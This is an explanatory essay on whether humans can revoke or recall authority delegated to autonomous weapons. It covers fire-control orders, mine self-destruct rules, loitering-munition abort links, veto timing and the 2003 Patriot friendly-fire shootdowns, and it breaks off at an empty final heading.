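# Can authority delegated to autonomous weapons be taken back?

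## What does it mean to delegate authority to a weapon and to take it back?

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. A commander who activates one delegates authority to it by deciding to let it take certain actions without further approval. Most public argument about these weapons concerns whether anyone should make that decision, rather than what happens when the commander later wants to undo it, for example because a ceasefire has begun or the software turns out to confuse buses with troop carriers.

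Militaries have used weapons that finish an attack by themselves since at least 1943. In May of that year, an air-dropped American torpedo called Fido first went into combat against German submarines, locating them by sound and steering itself in. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, tells this history in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing ship's gun, came later, and its operator can hand over to an algorithm when too many missiles are coming in at once. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that last rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons, told Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed them since the early 1980s.

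States have never agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the US definition depends mainly on what the human operator does, not on how sophisticated the machine is, so a weapon with 1980s electronics can qualify when a far more sophisticated drone does not. The January 2023 wording, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), also includes weapons that an operator can override, provided they need no further input to attack. That wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the policy within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

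### In, on and out of the loop

Specialists usually describe the person's role in relation to a loop, the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. A familiar example is the basic type of small one-way drone that Ukrainian pilots fly into targets by video link.

With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself, but a person can veto the attack. For example, the Patriot air-defence system has an automatic mode for raids large enough to overwhelm its operators. The operators watch it work and can quickly return it to manual control.

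With a human out of the loop, a person can do neither. Sea mines are the oldest example, and the American CAPTOR of 1979 was an elaborate one. It sat anchored in deep water, ignored surface ships, listened for the sound of a hostile submarine and then released a torpedo. (US policy leaves mines out of its definition, so CAPTOR is not officially an autonomous weapon. By the definition above it is.)

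These labels describe how a weapon is used as much as the weapon itself. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final call on each target. That puts the human in the loop, though nobody watching the drone from the ground could tell.

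The loop also fits badly with the official categories, because US policy classifies a weapon by who chooses the target, while taking authority back depends mostly on whether someone can still stop the attack. If a pilot picks out an enemy radar and fires a missile that homes in on radar signals, the missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. But no one supervises it after launch, and no one can stop it if the radar turns out to be on the roof of a school. A Patriot battery in automatic mode counts as autonomous, yet its crew can stop it from firing again.

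### Legal authority and permission state

The Altius also shows a gap between what a commander may lawfully order and what the software will carry out. The U.S. Army's field manual *FM 3-01* (2020) describes authority as the right and power to judge, act or command, and lets commanders delegate it. When an air battle intensifies, they may delegate authority to fire as far down as the leader of a single team with an Avenger missile launcher. The commander is still responsible for what subordinates do. Work's paper for CNAS applies the same rule to machines, arguing that the law of war binds persons and that only persons can make the legal judgments it requires.

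"Delegating authority to a weapon" is shorthand. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, says more precisely that the weapon has no legal authority, only a permission state, which is the set of actions its software may carry out at a given moment without new human input. These permissions can be withdrawn separately, so a drone may lose permission to attack but keep permission to navigate, track a target, relay data or fly to a safe area. Annett and Giordano (2025) similarly argue in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* that autonomy belongs to particular functions of a system and never to the system as a whole. A hardware interlock is different from a permission state because it is a physical device that blocks an action unless set conditions hold, whatever the software commands.

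A weapon's permission state can become narrower or broader than the commander's legal authority. Suppose a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it finds something to attack, loses its radio link and satellite navigation, and its software narrows its permissions as designed. The commander's legal authority hasn't changed, but the weapon will not act on it.

The opposite case is more worrying. In an article for Just Security, Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks, which aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. US policy leaves unclear whether the original order still covers a single tank hiding nearby, but the software may hold the same permission it held at launch. If the commander now withdraws that permission, this is a revocation even if the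 drones have not received the message. But it makes a difference to the crew of the hidden tank, or to a family in a house beside it, only if the message reaches the drones.

### How people already do this with each other

Air-defence troops are routinely given permission to fire and have it withdrawn, because they have to shoot quickly in airspace that friendly aircraft also use. The U.S. Army's *ATP 3-01.81* (2023), a manual on defence against drones, defines the orders. Under "weapons free", a unit may fire at any drone that it has not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at drones it has identified as hostile, so it may not fire at unidentified ones. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it to. A headquarters can set one order for drones and another for helicopters, or a separate order for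 a particular block of airspace.

A commander can widen, narrow and withdraw this delegation by radio, which probably makes it the best existing model for the kind of delegation people would like to have with machines. Even "weapons hold" leaves a unit its right of self-defence, which another manual, the U.S. Army's *ATP 3-01.8*, treats as inherent in all the rules. A machine has no inherent rights, so someone must have built in beforehand anything it may still do at its narrowest setting.

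Under the same manual, units that lose all contact with headquarters normally keep following the rules in force when contact was lost, but any change already scheduled still takes effect on time. A change scheduled in advance can therefore revoke authority without radio contact. The nearest equivalent in a machine is an expiring authorisation, which lapses after a set time unless a person renews it.

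Air defenders also distinguish between stopping the next shot and stopping one already in the air. "Cease fire" tells units to stop shooting at an aircraft but keep tracking it. "Engage hold" prevents a Patriot battery in automatic mode from attacking a given target. In both cases, missiles already in flight carry on to the target. Only "hold fire", an emergency order, also covers missiles in flight, which the crew must divert or destroy "if technically possible". From here on, recall means any act that stops a weapon or system before it does what it was authorised to do. "Cease fire" is a revocation, and "hold fire" is a revocation together with an attempted recall.

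The model is limited because it has no equivalent of a gunner who may notice, even with the radio dead, that an order is out of date. A change in a permission state takes effect only if the message arrives and the software executes it, or if someone built the condition for it into the weapon before launch.

### Four things that might be withdrawn

Talk of taking authority back covers four different acts, and an army could manage one of them while failing at the others.

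The narrowest way to take authority back is to recall a weapon already released. The operator or crew that launched it would do this, but a missing radio link or a short abort window could prevent them. The abort window is the time between the first sign that an attack should stop and the last moment it can be stopped. The American CBU-105 dispenser, for example, releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each one picks its own target and strikes within seconds.

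The next case is a permission held by a machine in the field. The commander who granted it, or an operator supervising the machine, would revoke it, but jamming could block the message or a software fault could keep it from taking effect. If the radio link fails, the machine does whatever its makers programmed it to do in that situation, which is called its lost-link behaviour. When drones work as a group, the revocation has to take effect at every node, meaning every machine in the network that can decide or act on its own.

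A defence ministry might also want to withdraw a whole class of fielded systems, for instance after a run of mistaken attacks, but units in combat might have nothing to replace them with. Two precedents offer weak reassurance. The Pentagon developed and successfully tested a small search-and-attack missile called LOCAAS, then declined to field it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search area or the length of the mission grew. The US Navy fielded an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that searched for its own target, and later retired it. Neither weapon was used in combat, so neither case shows that a force can give up a weapon it is fighting with.

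The widest case is a force's reliance on autonomous weapons in general. A government and its legislature would need years to reverse it, and a lack of people trained to fight any other way could prevent them. Such reliance grows through new units and careers as well as purchases. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that in October 2026 the US Army's acting secretary ordered new autonomous units across aviation, armour, artillery and engineering, and more career fields in robotics. Ukraine gives some idea of how far dependence can go. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties there, though that figure covers all drones, including those that a pilot steers all the way.

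### Irreversible acts and irrevocable delegations

A killing is irreversible whether the weapon is a rifle or a drone, so irreversibility alone cannot be an objection to delegating authority to machines. An irrevocable delegation is different because no one can stop the next killing.

A weapon's action can be irreversible even when the delegation behind it is revocable or short-lived. A homing missile that nobody can recall will do something irreversible once, and the delegation ends with the missile. A Patriot battery in automatic mode may also irreversibly shoot down the wrong aircraft, but the crew can take it out of automatic mode before it fires at a second one. The danger is greater when permission to attack remains in force after the first mistake, no one can reach the weapons, and either one weapon can attack repeatedly or a thousand single-use weapons run the same software. People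 may learn after the first killing that something is wrong from an audit trail, the record of inputs, permissions, decisions and actions used to reconstruct events, but they can use that knowledge to stop further attacks only if the delegation is still revocable.

### Recallable and irreversible deployments

A deployment, meaning a particular use of a particular weapon, is recallable if people can still stop its harmful effect in time and irreversible if no available human action can stop it.

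Experts disagree about whether the second kind is acceptable. Annett and Giordano want human command to keep the ability to intervene, redirect or terminate at every level, even if this causes some delay. Work, in a CNAS paper, calls a blanket rule like this neither realistic nor desirable. Supervising the 40 munitions from one CBU-105 would take 40 operators, and commanders under such a rule might go back to unguided bombs, which kill more bystanders.

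Nathan Wood (2026), an ethicist at Hamburg University of Technology, goes further, arguing that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even when no one can override it, provided people set its targets and limits before release. Wood compares it to an office thermostat that its owner can adjust only early in the morning. If the owner forgets that a colleague with a medical condition is visiting, and the colleague finds the room too cold, the thermostat was still under the owner's control.

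This seems right about responsibility but less convincing about control, because the owner could have thought of the visit that morning. If the colleague instead telephones at noon to say she is coming, the owner has a good reason to change the setting but no way to do it. Limits set in advance help only to the extent that they happened to allow for such a call. Commanders often want to stop an attack because of this kind of news.

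A deployment can also change from recallable to irreversible during the flight. Operators of early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, steered it for most of the flight and gave up control at the final dive, at a moment they chose. With some Ukrainian drones, Russian jamming can force the change. As Horowitz described them to Schneider, a pilot flies the drone towards its target, and if jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre, the drone can go on alone and strike something from its library of permitted targets. The deployment is then irreversible unless the signal returns before impact. A commander who sends such a drone into heavy jamming should probably treat the whole flight as irreversible from launch, since jamming may end the chance to call it off at any point.

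## Which weapons can be stopped after release?

A weapon can be stopped after release only if someone can get a command to it before it strikes and the weapon can do something else when the command arrives. A crewed bomber meets both conditions until it drops its bombs. Many weapons are built with no means of recall, including today's nuclear ballistic missiles, which can neither receive a command after launch nor act on one. A weapon built to be recalled can also lose that ability in flight, as happens when jamming cuts the link between a Ukrainian drone and its pilot.

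### Ballistic missiles

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly from the United States to Russia, and its engines burn for only the first five minutes. It then coasts for 20 to 25 minutes on an arc determined by gravity (Allen and Levin, 2024, *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*). In the last minute or so, the shell around the warhead re-enters the atmosphere surrounded by ionised gas, which blocks radio until a few seconds before detonation. No command can bring the missile back, because it has no engine left to turn around with and no way to land.

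A command could still destroy a ballistic missile after launch if the missile carried a destruct device. Range safety officers can do this to American test missiles, and GPS Daily reports that a Minuteman III was deliberately destroyed over the Pacific after an unexpected fault during a test. The armed missiles in silos carry no such device. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, calculated that a satellite could send the destruct signal with a 12-watt transmitter. A 32-bit code for the signal would have more than four billion combinations, so an enemy who could try 100 of them would have about one chance in 43 million of guessing it. Time was a harder problem, because people might need longer than the five-minute boost phase to notice an unauthorised launch and decide what to do. They would probably have to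 destroy the missile later, in space.

Physics prevents these weapons from returning after release, but they could be built with a device to stop them. Governments leave the device out because they fear an enemy would use it against them, a worry that comes more from nuclear strategy than from engineering.

### Mines and the first rules on recall

A mine may lie in place for years, which leaves plenty of time to stop it, but usually nobody can get a command to it. A simple contact mine has no receiver, seawater absorbs most radio signals, and an army that has retreated may no longer hold the ground where its mines are. Mines, the oldest autonomous weapons, also go on killing fishermen and farmers after their military purpose has ended, which is why states have been writing rules about stopping them for more than a century.

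Hague Convention VIII of 1907 forbids states to lay drifting contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. It also requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes to become harmless once they have missed their target.

Each of these rules concerns a weapon that is no longer where its user meant it to be. The drafters required a mechanism inside the weapon that would respond when this happened, without anyone having to signal to it. This is close to what engineers now call lost-link behaviour.

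The drafters asked much less of states whose anchored mines stayed in place. These states promised to "do their utmost" to make the mines harmless "within a limited time", but the drafters did not specify how long. If the states stopped watching the mines, they had to warn shipowners of the danger zones as soon as military needs allowed. A state that did not yet own mines of the required design only had to convert its stock as soon as possible.

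The convention also applied only if every state in the war had joined it, so it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, according to the legal study *1907 Hague Convention VIII*. Nor does it cover modern influence mines, which react without contact to things like a ship's magnetism or noise. The study still concludes that the convention has influenced customary law, the rules that bind states through their settled practice. The Hague rules are therefore good evidence that states accepted the idea of a weapon that disarms itself, but poor evidence that the idea works in wartime.

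### Timers in land mines

States eventually agreed on numerical limits for land mines in the 1996 version of Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published the full text as *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005). The protocol distinguishes self-destruction, in which a built-in mechanism destroys the mine, from self-deactivation, in which the mine stops working because an essential part, such as a battery, has irreversibly run down.

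The Technical Annex sets the strictest limits for anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance by guns, rockets or aircraft. At least 90% of activated mines must self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

Suppose an army scatters 10,000 such mines and they only just meet the standard. By day 30, 1,000 of them have failed to destroy themselves, and on day 120 ten can still kill. If none of the 1,000 destroys itself late, the backup has to disable 990 of them, a success rate of 99%. Neither mechanism has to be extraordinarily reliable to achieve that low final figure, because a mine remains deadly only if both fail.

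A timer can work where a recall signal cannot because nobody has to know where the mine is or transmit anything to it, and the enemy has no signal to jam. A battery makes a particularly good backup. A fault in the self-destruct mechanism may well leave the mine live, but the battery still runs down. This helps only if the mine needs the battery to fire, since a mine with a purely mechanical pressure fuse would go on working without one.

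But nobody can bring the timer forward. If a ceasefire begins on day three, a mine that meets the standard may stay live for another 27 days. A commander who wants to stop it sooner has to send people to clear the ground.

The limits also have gaps. They apply to hand-laid anti-personnel mines too, unless soldiers mark, fence and monitor the minefield and clear it before they leave. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need comparable mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol sets no percentages for them. A state could delay compliance for up to nine years for mines it had made before the protocol came into force.

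These figures are standards for design and construction. They do not show how often mines fail after weeks in mud or frost, and "one in 1,000" is not a record of what happened in any war. The states that agreed on the figures did not rely on them either, since they also undertook to clear, remove, destroy or maintain all minefields without delay once fighting ends, with no exemption for mines whose timers should have run out. This is sensible because a mine with a dead battery still contains its explosive, and a deminer cannot tell it from a live one by looking.

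Other munitions fail to work as designed often enough that states added a separate protocol about them to the CCW in 2003. Protocol V covers, among other things, munitions that "should have exploded but failed to do so". The ICRC expected that it could significantly reduce the number of civilians killed and injured after conflicts. Parties must clear these remnants from territory they control, but measures to make munitions more reliable are voluntary.

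### Fire-and-forget missiles

A fire-and-forget missile steers itself to its target after launch and takes no further instructions. The American Sidewinder, one of the best known, homes in on heat and was first used in combat in 1958, as Work recounts for CNAS. It flies for well under a minute, so a recall order would rarely arrive in time even if the missile could receive one.

Newer munitions may identify targets more accurately without being any easier to stop. Horowitz described one kind to Schneider that flies to an area, uses an image classifier to look for Russian tanks, and destroys the first one it finds. Nobody can recall it after launch. Better recognition makes the weapon less likely to pick the wrong object, but an attack may also need to be called off because of a ceasefire or because the tank's crew has just surrendered.

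The Pentagon had to weigh whether to include a data link when it developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a search-and-attack missile that it tested but never fielded. The missile could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles, an area about nine miles across. A data link would have let an operator approve or reject an attack, but according to CNAS, it would also have raised the missile's cost and created new vulnerabilities.

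### Harpy and Harop

Two Israeli loitering munitions can be compared more closely because they share an airframe and a manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). Soldiers program the earlier one, Harpy, on the ground and launch it from a canister, usually on a truck. It flies to a set area and circles for hours, searching for radar signals. If it detects a signal that matches its stored library of air-defence radars, it dives at the radar.

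IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) lists "Fire and Forget" among the weapon's highlights and calls it "fully autonomous and independent". In a 2015 message, however, a company spokesperson wrote that "there is always a man-in-the-loop in all target acquisition processes". Saxon quotes the message in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016), contrasts it with IAI's promotional material, and concludes that the last human decision with Harpy is the decision to launch. The current brochure supports that conclusion.

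Harpy automatically breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting, according to The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), an article written with IAI's help. The enemy radar crew can therefore stop a Harpy by switching off their radar, even though the soldiers who launched it cannot stop it.

For Harop, IAI replaced the radar-listening sensor with a camera and added a two-way data link. Harop still flies to its search area by itself, but an operator watches the video, picks the target and orders the attack. The attack "may be aborted if required", according to IAI's brochure *HAROP* (2025). When IAI launched a naval version, it said the reason for aborting was to avoid collateral damage (IAI, 2017). After an abort, the operator can use the same munition against another target until its nine hours of flight time run out.

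The link has drawbacks. It reaches only about 200 kilometres, which limits how far away the weapon can be used under supervision. It also takes up people's attention. The Aviationist describes an operator with several Harops in the air choosing one to search and attack while the others are only monitored. A weapon that sends back video also gives off radio signals that an enemy can look for.

The link can fail even without enemy jamming. At sea there are few relays to pass the signal on, and the ship that sends it keeps moving, so IAI had to adjust the communications for the naval version. On land, at a distance of 200 kilometres, the curve of the earth blocks the direct link between a ground antenna and a drone flying below roughly 2,400 metres. If Harop dived steeply from Harpy's maximum altitude of about 4,600 metres, at Harpy's top speed of 225 knots, it would reach the ground in some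 40 seconds, and the operator could not abort the attack over a direct link during the last 20.

A relay can avoid this. While IAI was still developing Harop, FlightGlobal mentioned a satellite link that would work throughout the flight. The operator would then depend on the satellite. The brochure also advertises immunity to jamming of satellite navigation, but that helps the drone determine its position and does not guarantee that an abort order gets through.

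A weapon can choose its own targets and still be recalled. Mini Harpy, a smaller model from the same company, carries both kinds of sensor and can attack a transmitting radar fully autonomously, yet The Aviationist reports that the operator can abort at any stage and send it back to circling. The original Harpy cannot be recalled because it has no link to an operator. Its autonomy only made it possible to work without one.

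### Linked missiles and crewed bombers

Designers can add a link to faster weapons too. Saxon notes that recent versions of the American Harpoon anti-ship missile let a person control the final attack. Cruise missiles are well suited to this because, unlike ballistic missiles, they have a running engine and a computer that steers them throughout their flight. Frankel suggested that an abort message could make a nuclear-armed cruise missile disarm its warhead, turn towards an ocean or the North Pole and climb to where others could see it, with only a small loss of range. Such missiles take hours to reach their targets, which leaves far more time to reconsider than an intercontinental missile does. But Allen and Levin say that nobody can recall a nuclear cruise missile today either.

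Whether a linked missile is easier to stop than a Harop depends on how long the missile is in flight. A commander has time to change the plan when a slow missile has hours left to fly, but may have almost none when a fast one is fired from nearby.

Crewed bombers are the easiest to recall because they are designed to return. They carry fuel for the journey back and can generally land with their weapons still on board. The crew can respond to a radio call and sometimes to what they see, such as a white flag or a crowd near the target. Once they release an ordinary bomb, they cannot call it back. If they instead launch a missile from several hundred kilometres away, their last chance to stop the attack comes much earlier, unless the missile has its own communication link.

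A crew may also be less able to stop an attack than it seems. Saxon, drawing on an Italian air force general's account, writes that on missions against targets selected in advance, pilots check that the weapon has the right coordinates and appears to be working, then drop it. Their superiors are responsible for making sure the target is the right one. On such a flight, a reason to stop would probably have to come from headquarters by radio, much as it would with a drone.

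### What designers can change

The most obvious change is to add a communication link, though links differ in what they allow. Allen and Levin propose a one-way link for nuclear missiles that could carry only an abort order, so the sender would have to find out by other means whether the missile had aborted. A two-way link with video can confirm the result. It can also show the operator a reason to abort that they would otherwise miss, such as a bus stopping next to the target.

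Extra fuel gives people more time to change their minds, but it also gives the weapon more time to make a mistake. Harop's nine hours of flight are mostly an advantage as long as its link works, but would be mostly a danger without one. The closer the target, the more fuel LOCAAS would have had left on arrival, and the larger the area it could have searched.

A timer can end the mission before the fuel runs out. The setting is hard to choose because the commander has to guess at launch how long the reasons for the attack will last. If the timer is too short, the mission ends before the weapon finds a target, and commanders will be tempted to set it longer next time.

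A limit on area protects only people outside the boundary. When the target moves, the area a weapon has to search grows with time, so a limit on area is hard to separate from a limit on time. The anti-ship Tomahawk searched the area that the target ship could have reached since launch. After half an hour, a ship that can make 30 knots may be anywhere within 15 nautical miles, a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour, the circle is four times as large and may contain more ships other than the target.

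Finally, a weapon's design determines what happens to it after an abort. IAI's smallest loitering munition, a backpack quadcopter called Rotem, can fly back to the soldier who launched it, who can then remove the warhead and reuse the drone. Harpy and Harop cannot land. According to The Aviationist, landing gear or a parachute would have added cost and weight and reduced their flight performance. If an operator calls off a Harop and finds no other target, the weapon still has to come down somewhere with its 15-kilogram warhead.

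## Can a human veto act in time?

A person can veto an attack only if four steps fit into the time left. Someone has to notice that something is wrong, decide to stop the attack and send the order, and then the machine has to respond. As a condition:

time to notice + time to decide + time to send + time to respond < time left before impact

If nobody can stop the weapon after launch, a human veto must come before launch rather than before impact, which is usually much harder.

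### Two worked examples

Suppose a ship's radar detects an object 10 kilometres away, coming straight at the ship at 680 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound. If it is a missile, it will hit in about 15 seconds (10,000 ÷ 680). The ship's defences are ready to shoot it down, and an officer has to judge whether it might be a friendly jet.

The officer can use only part of the 15 seconds. Suppose the interceptor flies at 1,000 metres a second and has to meet the missile at least two kilometres from the ship. The missile reaches that point after 11.8 seconds. The interceptor needs two seconds to get there, so it must launch within 9.8 seconds. If the radar takes two seconds to form a reliable track, and the order and the launcher take another second, the officer has less than seven seconds to notice a problem and decide.

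If the officer is still undecided when time runs out, the mode chosen in advance determines which mistake can happen. With a human in the loop, the system holds its fire, and if the missile is real, it hits the ship. With a human on the loop, the system fires and may kill a friendly crew.

In the second example, one operator supervises a system that proposes 50 attacks a minute, which leaves an average of 1.2 seconds for each. Slower weapons don't help much, because even if every drone needs half an hour to reach its target, new proposals arrive faster than the operator can read them. An operator who needs ten seconds to check a proposal can check six a minute, so 44 go unexamined, and checking all 50 would take nine operators.

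If an army asks the operator to review only doubtful cases, the machine has to select them, and the operator will never see the cases in which the machine is confident but wrong.

### How Patriot came to fire automatically

Some of the best-documented failures of a human veto occurred during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Army air defence for more than 35 years, gives the background in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

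In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless the operator halts it, while in semi-automatic mode the operator must authorise each shot. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft and misidentification is much more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance instructing crews not to use the automatic mode. The guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on the mode, without success. After the 2003 shootdowns, one of the Army's lead technical investigators told him that the paper had predicted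 everything that happened.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The pilot had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet. On the ground, a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, on its radar display, apparently heading straight for them. The system sent the coded signal used to identify friendly aircraft but received no reply. The crew fired, and the interceptor killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

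The RAF board found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007) instead gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users. The board and Hawley may have counted from different starting points. The board's figure seems more reliable, because it had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. Hawley mentions the ten seconds only in passing, as an example of how little time crews have against ballistic missiles, and this crew did not think it was facing one.

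If the minute is right, the crew had time for a veto. They wouldn't even have needed to recognise the Tornado. The board thought that if they had simply waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting is hard for people who believe a missile is about to hit them, and everything around this crew pushed them towards firing:

- The Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They had practised recognising threats, but not false alarms.
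- The software's description of an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use worldwide, rather than the ones Iraq was known to have, so a descending Tornado fitted it.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider air picture. (The board called this "autonomous" operation. It meant that the battery was isolated, and had nothing to do with automatic firing.)
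- Coalition aircraft used two identification codes. The battery had never loaded one of them, and the Tornado's equipment for the other had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit.

The crew could have doubted the machine, but they had almost no way to check it. US Central Command also concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed their procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

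The RAF board wrote that the crew launched the missile, but its summary doesn't specify the firing mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating protocol during the war as "largely automatic".

### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before it fired again. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This looks like a sensible way to restore a human decision.

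It failed within two weeks. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the place where the missile should have been, it switched on its seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*.

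Hawley believes the director only wanted to ready a launcher, and either didn't know or forgot under pressure that doing so would fire it. But Central Command's investigators, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, wrote that the command centre's staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests that the staff meant to shoot. The investigators also found that someone had violated launch procedures.

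The disagreement matters for anyone designing a veto. In Hawley's account, the second look never happened, because one order both prepared the launcher and let it fire. In Central Command's account, people did look again and accepted the machine's identification. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and the command centre all took the jet for an Iraqi missile. Two batteries reporting the same missile must have looked like confirmation, though both were using the same kind of radar and software.

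The interceptor could still have been aborted in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so, because it judged the available evidence sufficient. Hawley thought this was hindsight. The director would have had only seconds after the launch to reject a report that everyone had just accepted.

### What the military changed

The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This was stricter than the "weapons hold" order, which lets units defend themselves. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get authorisation, so in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

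This revocation worked quickly, but the military could accept it only because the threat had ended. In 2017 the Air Force still had the authority to approve Patriot shots.

The slower repairs went less well. The Defense Science Board called for operators to have more control, which meant new software, displays and training. The Army revised the software and tried out a larger command post, so that the decision would no longer rest with two people in a van. It also began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2007 that mistaken shootdowns like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent" when the Army tested the new software. Ten years later, Hawley wrote that training was not much longer than before and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming good at this one. In Britain, the RAF's reviewing commander recommended a cockpit warning for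 every kind of identification failure and a check of each aircraft's equipment after take-off.

The Defense Science Board's numbers help explain why trust in the system was so hard to correct. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties during the war, and a rate of one in about 20,000 makes the system look reliable. But American units made only 11 engagements, nine against enemy missiles and two, or 18%, against friendly aircraft. A crew deciding whether to veto needs the 18% figure, because it faces that decision only after the system has raised an alarm.

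### Why people leave the veto unused

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than it deserves. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it on 9,000 adults in nine countries. The participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so the study can't show how an air-defence crew would behave. But it does suggest that a short course could make operators trust AI more than they would without one.

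Colin Holbrook and colleagues simulated the decision to kill more closely in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Across two experiments, 558 people saw images briefly, judged whether each showed enemies or civilians, and then heard a robot's randomly chosen opinion before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their judgement in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. Nobody's life was at stake, though, and the images were hard to read, so some deference was understandable. A Patriot crew had better grounds for trust, since their system was right nine times out of 11.

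Supervising a system that rarely errs is also dull. The general who asked for Hawley's review described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can stay alert under those conditions and then quickly work out what is happening. Operators' skills also fade. According to a 2003 Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of their ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

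In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp expect operators to become more reluctant to overrule a system as it proves more accurate. They want armies to encourage operators to step in, but also to hold them responsible for unjustified interventions that make things worse. It seems hard for an army to do both, because an operator who knows that the machine is nearly always right, and that a wrong veto may be punished, will probably not overrule it.

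People who are fully in charge can still act on a mistaken picture of what is happening. In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two American jets over the Red Sea within about a minute, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). It hit one jet, whose crew ejected, and missed the other. The investigation found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the ship's command team could not help the captain regain it.

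Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, made a similar mistake in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the target was the enemy, Ramos approved the shot, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) still wants people to make such decisions in close combat, with machines pointing out contradictions in the evidence. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in simpler settings, such as the open ocean or structured airspace. The two Patriot cases count against including airspace, because Kuwait's airspace had published routes, heights and speeds, and the Tornado was following them.

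### Who authorised an attack that nobody could veto?

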